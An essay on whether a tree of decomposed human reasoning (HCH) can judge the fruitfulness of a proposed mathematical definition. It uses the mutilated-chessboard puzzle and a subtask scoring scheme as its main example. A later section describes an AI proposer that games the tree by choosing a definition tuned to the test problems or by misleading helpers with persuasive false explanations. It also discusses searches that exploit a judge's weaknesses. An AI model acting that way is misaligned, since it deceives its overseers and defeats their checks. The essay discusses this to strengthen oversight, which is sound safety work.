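# Judging a Proposed Definition's Fruitfulness Versus Generating It in Decomposed Reasoning

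## What the tree is, what a fruitful definition is, and the two questions

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI safety research. A person has to answer a hard question and may ask assistants for help. Each assistant is a copy of that person and has assistants of the same kind. Paul Christiano (2018) proposed it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016, as the best way he then knew to specify precisely a person's "enlightened judgment". The person and the copies split a hard question into easier ones, and none of them has to see the whole.

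Mathematics is an awkward case for this idea. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden observes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that mathematicians often make finding the right definition a research goal in its own right and count success as an advance in knowledge. It is easier to picture many people dividing up the work of a proof than dividing up the work of noticing that a field lacks a concept. But inventing a definition is a different job from judging a proposed one, and a group that is hopeless at the first might be passable at the second.

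### The HCH tree

In Christiano's definition, a person named Hugh has a question-answering machine. When Hugh asks it a question, the machine returns the answer Hugh would give if he were asked that question and had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. These consultations form a tree, with the original question at the top and each person's sub-questions branching off below. Each person in the tree is a node.

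Specifying a particular HCH tree means choosing the person, his tools, how long each node may work, and what form messages may take (plain text of at most a page, for example). Each node receives a question, works for perhaps an hour, sends out sub-questions, and must return an answer before its time runs out. The clock stops while helpers work on the sub-questions, so their answers seem immediate to the node. The only information a node has is the question, the messages it receives, and what the person already knew.

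Readers of Christiano's post asked how the process ever finishes, since if Hugh only passes each question on, the splitting never ends and nobody does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that the scheme works if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits only the ones he can't. In Vaniver's example, Hugh sees that he could prove a conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each one to a separate copy of himself. The copy who gets A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas, and the copy who gets the first of those proves it directly. The results then travel back up. Vaniver added that copies in different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times, since none of them knows about the others.

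Every lemma in that example uses words from the conjecture, or at least words Hugh already knew, so nobody coins a concept. The example doesn't rule out that someone could, but splitting a goal into lemmas is the part of mathematics for which the tree looks most natural.

Another commenter asked how much a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per node and a day for each person, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or some three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some extra help in handling long texts, and said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. This is a serious worry for definitions in particular, because general relativity rests on layers of them, and each person would have to learn the ones they need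 within their day before using them.

### Weak and strong forms

In the weak form of HCH, a node sends a helper a question, gets an answer, and has no further contact with it. In the strong form, a node can have a longer exchange with its helpers. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable picture of his views, describes strong HCH as also letting the people communicate directly with each other and read and write to a shared external memory. Zhu notes that most people mean the weak form by HCH, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

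A large part of the difference is how much text a node can pass on. Ought, an organisation that studied how to break down tasks, points out in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that workers who must pass everything to each other explicitly can't even sort a list of a million items, because nobody can hand the list to the first worker. Pointers, which are short labels that stand for text stored elsewhere, solve this by letting a node forward a whole library without reading it.

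In the weak form, anyone who wants a helper to use a new definition has to write it into the question, along with whatever known results make it useful, and the helper has to do the same for the next level down. In the strong form, they can put the definition in the shared memory. Zhu considers a similar case, in which a tree of people who know no calculus have to work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this sounds difficult for the weak form and possible for the strong one, where knowledge can accumulate in the memory, though he says he is still somewhat confused about the details.

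Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, compared the forms more formally by asking which problems each could solve under ideal conditions. He assumed that the person reliably solves any problem whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and that machines trained to stand in for the helpers do so perfectly. In his basic construction, each node carries out one step of a long computation, writes down the current state, and asks a helper to continue from there. A refined version, in his follow-up post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), lets the weak form solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. The strong form can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all.

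So if a tree never invents a good definition, the reason is not that it lacks the computing power in principle. But we can infer little from these results about what people would do with a practical number of nodes. In the discussion under Hubinger's first post, one reader objected that complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while humans have fixed limits, so a person can solve a tiny instance of a "hard" problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together.

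### Why anyone wants to divide up thinking

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided into small tasks for workers who do not see the whole. In the essay series *Factored Cognition*, Rafael Harth instead uses the term for the process of repeatedly breaking difficult problems into simpler ones.

AI safety researchers care about decomposed reasoning because they want to supervise systems whose work a single person cannot check. In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, a person starts with a weak AI system, uses several copies of it as assistants to produce or assess better answers than he could alone, and trains a new system on the result. He then repeats the process with the new system as the assistant. Zhu warns against picturing the trained system as a tree of little humans, because no system in the process thinks like that. The tree is more a standard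 for which ways of thinking the overseers would approve of.

A related proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that iterated amplification has an implicit tree of questions and sub-questions, and that a debate follows one path down such a tree until it reaches a claim a human can check. Debate demands less of people than an HCH tree, where they must find the right way to break up the question themselves. In a debate, a good breakdown only has to exist, because the AI systems look for it and the judge just verifies the last step.

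Inventing a definition differs from assessing one in the same way. If an AI system proposes a new concept and builds its arguments on it, the people overseeing the system need some way to tell whether the concept is good, so that they aren't taking it on trust, but they don't need to have thought of it themselves.

### What a definition does in logic

An explicit definition introduces a new name for something that the existing vocabulary can already express. "*n* is prime" is short for "*n* is not 1, and only 1 and *n* divide *n*". In general, for a new predicate *P*, the definition has the form

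∀x ( P(x) ↔ φ(x) )

where φ is a formula in the old vocabulary that does not contain *P*, and *x* is its only free variable. Mathematicians also speak of finding the right definition when they revise the meaning of an old word, and Tappenden discusses both activities. "Definition" by itself will mean a new name unless the text says otherwise.

Logicians require such a definition to be eliminable, meaning that every statement containing *P* has an equivalent one without it. They also require it to be conservative, meaning that it doesn't let anyone prove a statement in the old vocabulary that they couldn't have proved without the definition.

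Both follow from the form above. In any proof that uses *P*, we can replace each *P*(*t*) with φ(*t*). The definition then becomes ∀x ( φ(x) ↔ φ(x) ), which is true by logic alone. The result is a proof without *P*, and if the original conclusion was in the old vocabulary, it is unchanged.

Before defining a function by a formula, one must also prove that the formula picks out exactly one value for each input. Otherwise, someone could define *r*(*n*) as the whole number whose square is *n*. Then *r*(2) squared would be 2, which would make 2 the square of a whole number, and it isn't.

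These checks keep errors out, and a node could do them with little more than the definition and a short proof. But they don't help decide whether a definition is worth having. Both "*n* is prime" and "*n* is prime or has exactly forty-one digits" pass, though nobody wants the second. No definition of this kind makes a statement in the old vocabulary provable if it wasn't already, so a good one must be valuable because it is fruitful, meaning that it makes important later results easier to find, state, prove or explain.

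### Frege and Carnap on fruitfulness

The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that definitions must show their worth by being fruitful, and that a definition is worthless if it could be left out of every proof without leaving a gap. This is hard to reconcile with eliminability, which he had recognised in his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), where he remarked that nothing follows from a definition that would not follow without it. Tappenden says that Frege never systematically developed his ideas about valuable concepts but left enough hints for others to attempt a reconstruction.

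Frege's best-known hint is a picture of concepts as regions on a plane. Some definitions only combine existing characteristics. A square, for example, is a rectangle with four equal sides, so its region is the overlap of two existing regions, and its border is made of lines that were already there. Frege thought the more fruitful definitions draw new boundary lines. One of his examples was the continuity of a function. In its usual modern form, the definition says that *for every* permitted error in the output *there is* a margin for the input that keeps the output within that error. Overlapping simpler regions can't produce this concept, because the margin depends on the error. Frege said that we cannot survey in advance what will follow from such definitions, and that they contain their consequences as a seed contains a plant, not as a house contains its beams.

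A node would gain little by applying part of this as a test and checking from a definition's form whether it merely recombines old concepts. A definition of continuity that ignored all points where the function takes the value 41 would still draw a new boundary, but a useless one. Tappenden also denies that one can tell from a definition's syntax whether the concept is artificial. Frege's remark about what one cannot survey is more troubling for the tree. If the consequences of the best definitions cannot be seen at the start, then judging a definition before anybody has used it may be much harder than judging it in hindsight.

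Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science and logician, gave a criterion that looks easier to apply. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he discussed how to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, as far as the other requirements allow, simple. He called a concept fruitful if it was useful for formulating many universal statements, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. His example was the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could say far more that was true of all the animals the new one covered.

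A literal count of the theorems in which the new concept appears is useless for judging its definition, although the counting could be divided among many workers. Tappenden notes that any theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them as trivial as "if A, then A and A". The same goes for universal statements about a newly defined concept. For instance, because every number is less than its successor, every prime is less than its successor, and so is every number that is prime or has forty-one digits. Every universal theorem about numbers yields one such statement for each definition, good or bad, so both concepts appear in infinitely many theorems. Counting only short statements does not separate them either, because this method yields exactly as many short ones for the bad concept as for the good one.

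Carnap can hardly have meant statements like these, and his own example involves facts that zoologists cared about. His criterion therefore depends on some standard for which statements are significant enough to count, and the text of a definition does not determine which ones are.

### Two questions about judging

One can doubt the premise that a tree might be unable to generate a good definition. Zhu argues that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones, so enough reflection will reach any of them. As an illustration, he supposes that somebody with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove it in two billion years. Nobody has measured any of those factors, and the argument assumes that more time can always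 make up for less insight, which a sceptic about definitions would deny.

A cruder way to generate definitions is to list them all. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^68 strings of 40 symbols. A tree with a perfect judge and an unlimited budget could go through them and keep the good ones, so in principle being able to judge definitions would be enough to generate them. No real budget is large enough for this. The case worth studying is therefore one where a candidate, or a short list of them, comes from outside, perhaps from a mathematician or an AI system, and the tree has to judge how fruitful it is.

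Can a tree that could not have generated a good definition still judge one through subtasks? The obvious method is to give workers the same problems with and without the definition and compare their results, which doesn't require any single worker to understand why the concept matters.

Does judging a definition itself require an overview, meaning an understanding of the whole field at once, including which problems matter and how its concepts fit together? Someone has to choose the problems for the comparison and decide how much each one counts. If only a person with an overview can do that well, then dividing up the work has not removed the need for an overview, and the tree's judgment is only as good as that person's list of problems.

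## How a tree could test a definition through subtasks

Suppose someone outside the tree proposes a definition, and the top node has to report whether it is worth adopting. The node can test this by comparing how well helpers do on subtasks with and without the definition.

The speaker in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' proposals for supervising AI systems often rely on the idea that evaluating a system should be easier than generating the work.

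### The procedure

A subtask test could run as follows.

1. The top node receives the candidate, meaning the text of the definition and any proved facts that come with it. Helpers check that the definition is a proper one and that the proofs are correct.
2. The top node chooses a test set of problems in the old vocabulary and gives each problem a weight.
3. It sends each problem to two helpers. One gets only the problem, and the other gets the problem and the candidate. Both have the same time limit, and both may pass parts of the problem to helpers of their own.
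4. Other nodes check the answers and record how much work each one took, including all the work further down the tree.
5. Nodes in between add up the differences in batches and pass the totals upwards. The top node ends up with one figure, and perhaps a line about where the savings occurred.

An HCH tree has an advantage here over an ordinary experiment. Someone who has already solved a problem will remember it the second time, so experimenters usually have to compare different people and hope that their abilities balance out. In the tree, both helpers are copies of the same person, and neither knows what the other is doing. But the copies also share everything that person learned earlier. If Hugh came across the idea at school, the copy without the definition will use it anyway, and the test will show no benefit from the definition.

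### The score

We can write the result for a candidate *d* as

V(*d*) = Σ w(*t*) [ c(*t* | L) − c(*t* | L + *d*) ] − k(*d*)

where the sum runs over the problems *t* in the test set. L is the existing vocabulary, together with the facts and methods the workers already have. The weight w(*t*) is the importance of a problem, c(*t* | L) is the cost of solving it with L alone, and c(*t* | L + *d*) is the cost with the definition added. The last term, k(*d*), is the cost of learning the definition. A positive score means that the definition saves more work than it takes to learn.

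How often to count k(*d*) depends on whether the test is meant to measure the definition's usefulness to mathematicians or to the tree. A mathematician learns a definition once and then uses it for years, but a node starts afresh with every question and has to reread the definition. A long definition might therefore save mathematicians work overall while adding to the work the tree has to do.

If a helper runs out of time before solving a problem, the tree can only record the time limit as the time needed, which makes the saving look smaller than it is. If both helpers run out of time, the recorded difference is zero, even if one came much closer to a solution.

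For such cases, the tree could borrow an idea from *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, in which the mathematician Asvin G. measures how informative a calculation is by how far it shifts a person's confidence in a conjecture. A move from 50% to 95% would make the calculation very informative. Both helpers could report how confident they are when time runs out. The tree would have to use problems that other nodes have already solved, because otherwise a definition that made people confidently wrong would also score well.

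### A chessboard with two squares missing

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Asvin G. uses the puzzle as an example of a problem that calls for a new concept. People who think only about placing dominoes can try one arrangement after another, but they learn almost nothing from each failure about the remaining arrangements.

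Now suppose the board is plain and someone proposes this definition: with rows and columns numbered from 1 to 8, a square is black if its row number plus its column number is even, and white otherwise. The test set consists of deciding, for every way of removing two squares from the board, whether dominoes can cover the rest. There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 such problems.

A domino can lie on the full board in 112 positions, 56 horizontal and 56 vertical. In each position it covers one black square and one white square, since moving to a neighbouring square changes the sum by one. So 31 dominoes always cover 31 squares of each colour. If the two missing squares have the same colour, the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no tiling exists. This short argument settles all 992 of the 2,016 problems in which the missing squares have the same colour.

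A rival definition calls a square black if its row number is even. It is just as short and precise, but it fails the check for all 56 horizontal positions, where both squares have the same colour. A tiling can therefore use more squares of one colour than of the other, so counting colours does not prove that any of the 2,016 removals makes a tiling impossible.

In the other 1,024 problems, the missing squares have different chessboard colours. The colour count doesn't rule out a tiling, but it doesn't supply one. Ralph Gomory found a tiling argument for all of these cases that uses a closed path visiting every square once. For example, the path can go up the first column and then back and forth along the other seven squares of each row, from the top row to the bottom. The colours alternate along the path, so removing one black square and one white square leaves one or two stretches, each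 with an even number of squares. Dominoes laid along each stretch cover it. *Tilings*, an introduction to such problems, also builds tilings by following a path from cell to cell.

Every step here fits comfortably in one node:

- A node with one domino position adds up two pairs of numbers and checks that exactly one sum is even.
- A node with one step of the path checks that the two squares share an edge, and there are 64 such steps.
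- A node with one of the 2,016 removals works out two colours.
- Another node puts the facts together and sees that 31 and 31 can't equal 32 and 30.

None of these people has to picture the whole board, or to have been capable of thinking of the colouring.

In a simple example with made-up times, each helper has an hour. Without the colouring, a helper spends the full hour on each impossible removal and gives up, but finds a tiling in ten minutes when there is one. With the colouring, an impossible removal takes one minute, and a possible one takes eleven because the helper checks the colours first. If all 2,016 problems have equal weight, the average saving is (992 × 59 − 1,024 × 1) / 2,016, or about 28.5 minutes. Subtracting five minutes for reading the definition each time gives a score of about 23.5. Colouring by rows makes no difference on the impossible removals, because the helper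 runs out of time with or without it. It adds a minute to each of the others and also takes five minutes to read, so it scores about −5.5.

But the chessboard colouring would score −6 if the test set included only the 1,024 removals that leave a board that can be tiled, so the verdict depends heavily on the choice of problems and weights.

### A definition and the idea of how to use it

The sums above assume that a helper who reads the definition will think of counting the colours, although the definition doesn't mention counting. The counting argument is obvious once someone points it out, but a helper working alone might spend the hour colouring squares and never find it. This fits Harth's contrast between searching for an explanation and being shown one. In the weak form of HCH, a helper who did find the argument couldn't tell those working on other problems, so the test would undervalue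 the definition.

The tree could send the definition together with advice to count, but then a good score might be due to the advice. To check this, it can send other helpers the same advice with the row colouring as a control. If the helpers with the chessboard colouring do much better than those with the row colouring, the advice alone can't explain the difference.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for programs that search for proofs, because the usual parity and counting argument is hard to translate into predicate calculus, the standard formal language for "for all" and "there is". The programs aren't given the coloured squares and would have to come up with that abstraction themselves.

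Results for resolution, a method in which each step combines two statements and cancels a part on which they disagree, support his conjecture. According to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), the size of any resolution proof for the standard encoding of an *n* × *n* board must grow exponentially with *n*. Extended resolution also lets a program name combinations of existing variables. These names are definitions in the sense used here, and they make compact proofs possible.

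The names in those compact proofs belong to a method that scans the board column by column and does arithmetic modulo 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by three. They don't stand for black and white squares. A person would probably find these definitions tedious, but the program does very well with them. So a subtask test measures how fruitful a definition is for a particular kind of worker, and a tree of people and a tree of programs might rank the same two definitions differently.

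Being allowed to introduce names isn't enough by itself, either. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a program that can use them, but two straightforward ways of running it on the chessboard still led to exponential growth. Someone who tested only those two ways might have concluded that definitions don't help with this puzzle.

The tools in L also matter. General algorithms for pairing things up can decide any domino tiling problem of this kind in a reasonable time, so the colouring would save a helper with such a program almost no time on an 8 × 8 board. The colouring would still explain why the tiling is impossible, but the score only counts explanations when they reduce the work needed for something else.

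### What the score can miss

Asvin G. argues that a better concept lets a person learn more from the same amount of searching, which is close to what V measures. He lists five properties that contribute to this. A varied test set should capture the value of information density (one step does the work of many), breadth (the concept helps with a whole family of problems) and transfer (it reveals shared structure in fields that seemed unrelated). Decomposability (the concept breaks a hard problem into parts that people can check separately) might score too high in a tree, because a tree benefits from it more than a mathematician working alone would.

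His remaining property, generativity, is harder to test. A generative concept raises questions that nobody was asking before. His example is the graph, a set of points joined by lines, which Euler's work on a puzzle about bridges introduced. People could then ask how many colours they need to colour the points so that no two joined points match. They could in principle translate this question into the old vocabulary, but nobody choosing a test set in that vocabulary would have thought of it.

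Even the chessboard colouring became more valuable in this way. A tree running the test in 1946 would have counted 992 removals in the colouring's favour and a wasted minute on the other 1,024 against it. Since Gomory's proof appeared in 1973, the two colours have been enough to settle all 2,016 removals.

A definition can also be valuable because people adapt it. *Tilings* discusses a board for which the chessboard pattern gives no information, while another colouring has 25 squares of each colour and rules out a tiling. A 10 × 10 board with tiles four squares long is an example. If we colour each square with one of four colours, depending on whether its row and column are odd or even, every tile covers an even number of squares of each colour. Each colour has 25 squares, which is an odd number, so no tiling exists. A subtask test of the chessboard pattern would give it no credit for leading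 to this colouring, because the helpers would try the pattern they received, find that it didn't help, and report a loss. The tree could let them modify the candidate, but then they would be doing some of the inventing.

### Generating by trying every expression

An unlimited tree could list every possible definition and use the subtask test to pick the best one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes a procedure based on the same idea. The procedure repeatedly draws a possible answer, has many copies of the current system work together to judge how good it is, and keeps it if it beats the best answer so far.

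A tree can divide the search for a definition symbol by symbol. Suppose each definition is a string of 15 symbols from an alphabet of 20. The top node asks 20 helpers for the best definition starting with each of the 20 symbols. Each helper does the same for the second symbol, and so on. After 15 levels, each bottom node has a single string and either rejects it as ungrammatical or runs a subtask test on it. Each node above then compares 20 scores and passes up the definition with the highest. The top node receives the best definition of that length without any node having to think of it.

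If a tree can reliably judge definitions through subtasks, it can also use this method to generate good ones, given unlimited resources. So anyone who thinks a tree can judge definitions it can't generate must be talking about a tree with limited resources.

The budget is a severe limit. There are 20^15 strings of this kind, or about 3.3 × 10^19. Testing each for an hour would take more than a billion trees of the size that Christiano's commenter asked about, each with 1.1 billion days of work. Even if only one string in a million were grammatical and the tree could discard the others without spending any time on them, testing the grammatical ones would take more than three billion years of a single person's time. A definition of continuity written out in full would be longer than 15 symbols.

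People who search for proofs face similar numbers. Asvin G. points out that a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 100^10, or 10^20, possible paths. People manage by dropping unpromising paths early. This is harder when subtasks test definitions, because a worker can't solve a problem with the first half of a definition, such as "A number is prime if it is not 1 and". A person with good taste might guess that an unfinished definition was promising, but that kind of taste is part of what the tree was supposed to lack.

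For a real tree, the outside proposer therefore has to narrow the field from 10^19 candidates to perhaps a few hundred.

### Lucky candidates

Searching through many candidates can make a worthless definition look good, even when the tree has enough compute for the search. A test score depends partly on which problems happened to be in the test set and how the helpers approached them. Suppose we measure scores in units of this noise, so that worthless definitions score zero on average with a standard deviation of one, and suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed. A single worthless definition then has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring above 3, but the best of a million will score about 4.9 by luck alone, and the best of a billion about 6.1.

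If one of the million definitions is good, with a true value of 3, about 1,350 of the worthless ones will still score above 3. The good one will probably score among them or just below, and the highest-scoring definition will almost certainly be worthless.

The usual remedy is to test the leading definitions again on new problems. Giving the old problems to new helpers would achieve little, because the helpers are copies of the same person and will tend to do the same thing when given the same question.

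Suppose the tree keeps the best 10,000 candidates and tests each on 16 times as many new problems, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The good definition has about a 75% chance of making it into this group, and if it does, its new score will be close to 3. The worthless candidates in the group got there by luck, so their new scores will average zero, and the best of them will score only about 1. This second round reduces the effect of luck and adds only 16% to the computation used in the first.

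It also holds up well as the search gets larger. Going from a million candidates to a billion raises the best lucky score from 4.9 to 6.1. To compensate, the tree needs only about 55% more problems per candidate, since noise falls with the square root of the number of problems. (The total bill still rises with the number of candidates, of course.)

An outside proposer, such as an AI system, could privately try a million definitions on problems like the tree's and submit only the one that did best. Its impressive record may be due to luck, but the tree receives a single candidate and has no evidence of the search. The tree should therefore ignore that record and test the definition on problems the proposer didn't have when it chose the definition.

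### Candidates that fit the test

Luck is not the only problem, because the judge may also have weaknesses. In the discussion under William_S's post, Wei Dai argued that a long enough search will eventually find an answer that exploits one of them to get a high score without being good, and that training will then make the system more likely to give that answer.

William_S agreed and suggested two possible remedies, though he thought neither had been worked out yet. The judge might spend more effort on each new candidate as the search goes on, or it might reject many answers that look good to keep the bad ones out. The first remedy assumes that enough effort will expose any bad answer. That assumption is reasonable for candidates that pass by luck, and the sums above show how little extra effort they require. It can fail for a candidate that fits the test itself.

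For example, call a square "stranded" if it has no neighbours left. No domino can cover a stranded square, so a board that has one can't be tiled. When only two squares are missing, this happens only if they are the two neighbours of a corner, which accounts for 4 of the 2,016 removals. Suppose the tree takes its problems from a puzzle book whose author likes to isolate corners this way. The new definition settles every one of them immediately. The tree retests it on a thousand fresh problems from the same book and gets the same result. The savings on these new problems are real, but retesting only gives stronger evidence that the definition is useful for that book. A proposer who knows where the problems come from can deliberately choose a definition that suits them.

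Wei Dai wondered whether it would help if the tree picked at random from the best-scoring share of candidates instead of choosing the top scorer. That would make it less likely to choose the candidate that best exploits the judge. This seems sensible if a good share of those top candidates are sound. But if only one definition in a million is good, a random pick from the best 10,000 would find it less than once in 10,000 attempts.

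A proposer can also mislead the helpers by sending, along with the definition, an explanation that persuades them they have solved a problem when they haven't, so that they finish early and do less work. Adding more helpers doesn't prevent this. The post *universality and security amplification* makes the point about copies of its author, Paul. A group of copies can outvote one that makes a rare, random mistake, but a clever argument that misleads one copy will also mislead ten copies who hear it.

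The tree can partly guard against this. Because an explicit definition is eliminable, the tree can require every solution to be written in the old vocabulary and send it to checkers who have never seen the definition or the explanation. A false solution would then have to pass checkers whom the proposer had no chance to persuade. Some solutions may be far too long to check when written out in full, and the tree would have to do without those or rely on the shorter versions.

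None of this helps with the puzzle book, where all the solutions are correct. The tree would have to detect that its problems are all of one kind, which a node with a single problem can't do. A node that compares many problems might find that all the boards have a cut-off corner, but it would also need the information that people want to tile other boards, and the book doesn't contain any other boards.

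## The argument that judging needs an overview

Nothing in the tree with the puzzle book indicated that people also want to tile boards with intact corners. A sceptic can generalise from this case and object that a subtask test works only if somebody picks the right problems, tries the definition together with the other ideas it needs, and understands it well enough to use it. The sceptic concludes that the test needs the overview that dividing the work was supposed to make unnecessary.

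### Choosing the problems

The top node may know little about the field a definition belongs to. It can ask helpers how important each problem is, and they can divide that question up too. Suppose people want problem A solved for its own sake, so A has a weight of 1. One helper works out that a solution to B would get someone halfway to solving A, so B gets a weight of 1/2. Another finds that C would get someone halfway to B, so C gets 1/4. In general,

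w(*t*) = a(*t*) + Σ m(*t*, *s*) w(*s*)

where a(*t*) is the value people put on solving *t* itself, and m(*t*, *s*) is the share of the work on another problem *s* that a solution to *t* would save. To estimate m, a helper only has to look at two problems at a time.

But someone has to supply the values a(*t*). If A is missing from the list, B and C look pointless, however carefully the helpers estimate the links. In an established field, the tree can start from a published list of open problems, but it then relies on the overview of the mathematicians who wrote the list. If Hugh is an expert himself, every node already has his sense of what matters, so nobody needs to pass it on. Neither option helps much in a new field.

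Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition that discusses how to choose the questions in a tree, doubts that helpers can do much of the choosing. He argues that people find better questions by answering earlier ones. When he began the series, he wrote up answers to two questions that seemed useful, and he says that only doing so made him realise they weren't good questions. If good questions depend on progress in this way, finding the perfect questions at the start is roughly as hard as solving the original problem.

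A test set doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose *p* is the share of the weight that goes to the impossible removals. With the made-up times from the chessboard example, the chessboard colouring scores 60*p* − 6 minutes, which is positive whenever *p* is above 10%. The top node will therefore reach the right verdict whether it gives the impossible removals 30% or 70% of the weight. The row colouring scores *p* − 6 minutes, which is negative under every possible weighting.

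Some comparisons need no weights. The chessboard colouring does at least as well as the row colouring on all 2,016 removals, so it is better however the problems are weighted. Such results become rare as the problems get more varied. If two definitions are equally likely to win on each of ten kinds of problem, and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins on all ten is only 1 in 512.

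So a rough idea of what matters is often enough, as long as the list includes the important kinds of problem. But it doesn't include problems that nobody has posed yet. Some helpers in the tree could study the definition and pose new questions, and others could rate them. However, it is as easy to pose new questions about a bad definition as about a good one. For example, one can ask how many numbers below 10^50 are prime or have exactly forty-one digits. To reject that question, the raters need a sense of what is worth knowing. They can't get it from the links between problems, because nobody has found out yet what the new questions lead to. The raters therefore need the overview that the top node would otherwise have needed.

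### Definitions that only work together

The row colouring fails every test by itself. A column colouring, in which a square is black if its column number is even, also fails every test by itself, but the two together solve Max Black's puzzle.

If alternate rows of the chessboard are coloured black, a vertical domino covers one black square and a horizontal one covers two or none. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore odd exactly when the number of black squares is odd. Removing two opposite corners leaves 31 black squares, so a tiling would need an odd number of vertical dominoes. This alone doesn't rule out a tiling. Colouring alternate columns instead shows that the number of horizontal dominoes would also have to be odd. The total would then be even, but a tiling needs 31 dominoes, so none exists. The same reasoning settles all 992 removals in which the missing squares have the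 same colour on an ordinary chessboard.

If applying both colourings takes two minutes and reading them takes ten, the pair scores about 17.5, while each colouring alone scores about −5.5. A tree that tests one definition at a time will therefore reject both. A helper who receives only the row colouring might rotate the board ninety degrees and count again, but the helper would then be supplying the second definition. In proof theory, the definitions that shorten proofs of the pigeonhole principle are an exact example of this joint value.

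At an hour per test, the tree could try every pair and triple from a list of 1,000 candidates, but not every group of four. The list contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Testing the triples would take about seven million days, which is less than 1% of the 1.1 billion days available to the tree that Christiano's commenter asked about. There are 41 billion groups of four, and testing them would take about 1.7 billion days. A new theory might introduce ten definitions that depend on each other, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten from the list.

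How serious this is depends on the size of the tree. A reader who summarised Harth's series for a newsletter objected to ruling out brute force, because iterated amplification aims to approximate enormous trees of perhaps 10^30 people. A tree of that size could assign several million people to each group of ten. The reader noted that a tree where everyone has two helpers reaches 10^30 people after about a hundred levels, so about a hundred rounds of training would be enough if each round worked perfectly. Harth excludes brute force because he thinks a trained system couldn't imitate it.

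Another reply is to let the proposer submit a whole package of definitions, which the tree tests together. This takes less work because it makes the search unnecessary. The proposer may need an overview to put the package together, but this doesn't count against the tree as a judge, because the tree doesn't have to propose definitions.

The tree still has to check the package for useless definitions, which is mostly mechanical. Suppose the package consists of the chessboard, row and column colourings. Any two of them are enough to settle the 992 removals, so a tree that tests only single removals might wrongly discard all three. To avoid this, it can remove one definition at a time and test what remains before removing another. The result depends on the order. If the tree removes the chessboard colouring first, it ends up with the row and column colourings and a score of 17.5. If it removes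 the row colouring and then the column colouring, it ends up with the chessboard colouring and a score of 23.5. The tree can be sure of finding the best selection by testing all eight. A package of twenty definitions has about a million selections, which a large tree can still test.

But the tree can only test the packages it receives. If the proposer sends the row colouring without its partner, the colouring fails, and the result doesn't show whether it is half of a useful pair or useless whatever it is combined with. A high score is therefore good evidence that a package is worth adopting, while a low score is much weaker evidence against it. Somebody would have to understand what the definition was for to know that a partner is missing.

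### Learning a concept before the time runs out

Larger packages also take longer to learn, and a helper who hasn't learned a concept properly can't show how useful it is.

Harth takes up this difficulty in *Intuition*, an essay in his series. He starts from an objection that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described on a podcast. The mathematician Ramanujan reportedly solved a hard problem by asking what form the answer should take, seeing that it had to be a continued fraction, and then seeing which one. This doesn't sound like something a group could do in small steps.

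Harth replies that all thinking is like this. People who catch a ball or know that eight times five is forty have no access to the computation behind it either, and they only speak of intuition when they can't explain the result afterwards. He uses the term "cognitive primitives" for operations that, as far as the person can tell, the brain performs in one such step. An expert chess player, for example, has primitives that turn a position into an estimate of how promising it is.

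A tree can't split a primitive into subtasks. It can either help people acquire new primitives or manage with those they already have. Harth thinks that new primitives usually come from talent and long experience with many examples. He mentions the popular claim that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, though he doubts it is literally true. That is a thousand ten-hour days, and if a thousand people each worked for one of those days, none of them would acquire the skill. *Intuition* accepts that people in the tree learn some things as they work, but concludes that a tree can start with an expert's primitives and can't add many to them.

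This biases a subtask test against unfamiliar concepts, because the test compares a beginner's use of the new concept with an expert's use of the old ones. Suppose a problem takes Hugh an hour with methods he has used for years. With a new definition, it takes him 90 minutes after a day of practice, but would take him 15 after most of a year. In a tree with a limit of about a day, the definition appears to add 30 minutes per problem, although a mathematician who adopted it would eventually save 45.

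The tree can correct for part of this by measuring how quickly people improve. It gives different helpers one, two, four and eight hours of practice, and they take 120, 110, 100 and 90 minutes to solve the problem. If every doubling of practice keeps saving ten minutes, the new definition will catch up with the old method after 64 hours, and nobody in the tree has to practise for that long to find this out. But the trend might level off at 80 minutes. It might also be flat for the first hundred hours, because some concepts are no use to people until they suddenly understand them, in which case the tree would measure no improvement.

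### Yudkowsky and Christiano on short-lived workers

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's plan, and Christiano answered them point by point. They disagreed, among other things, about whether many people who each work for a day can together reach an understanding that none of them has individually.

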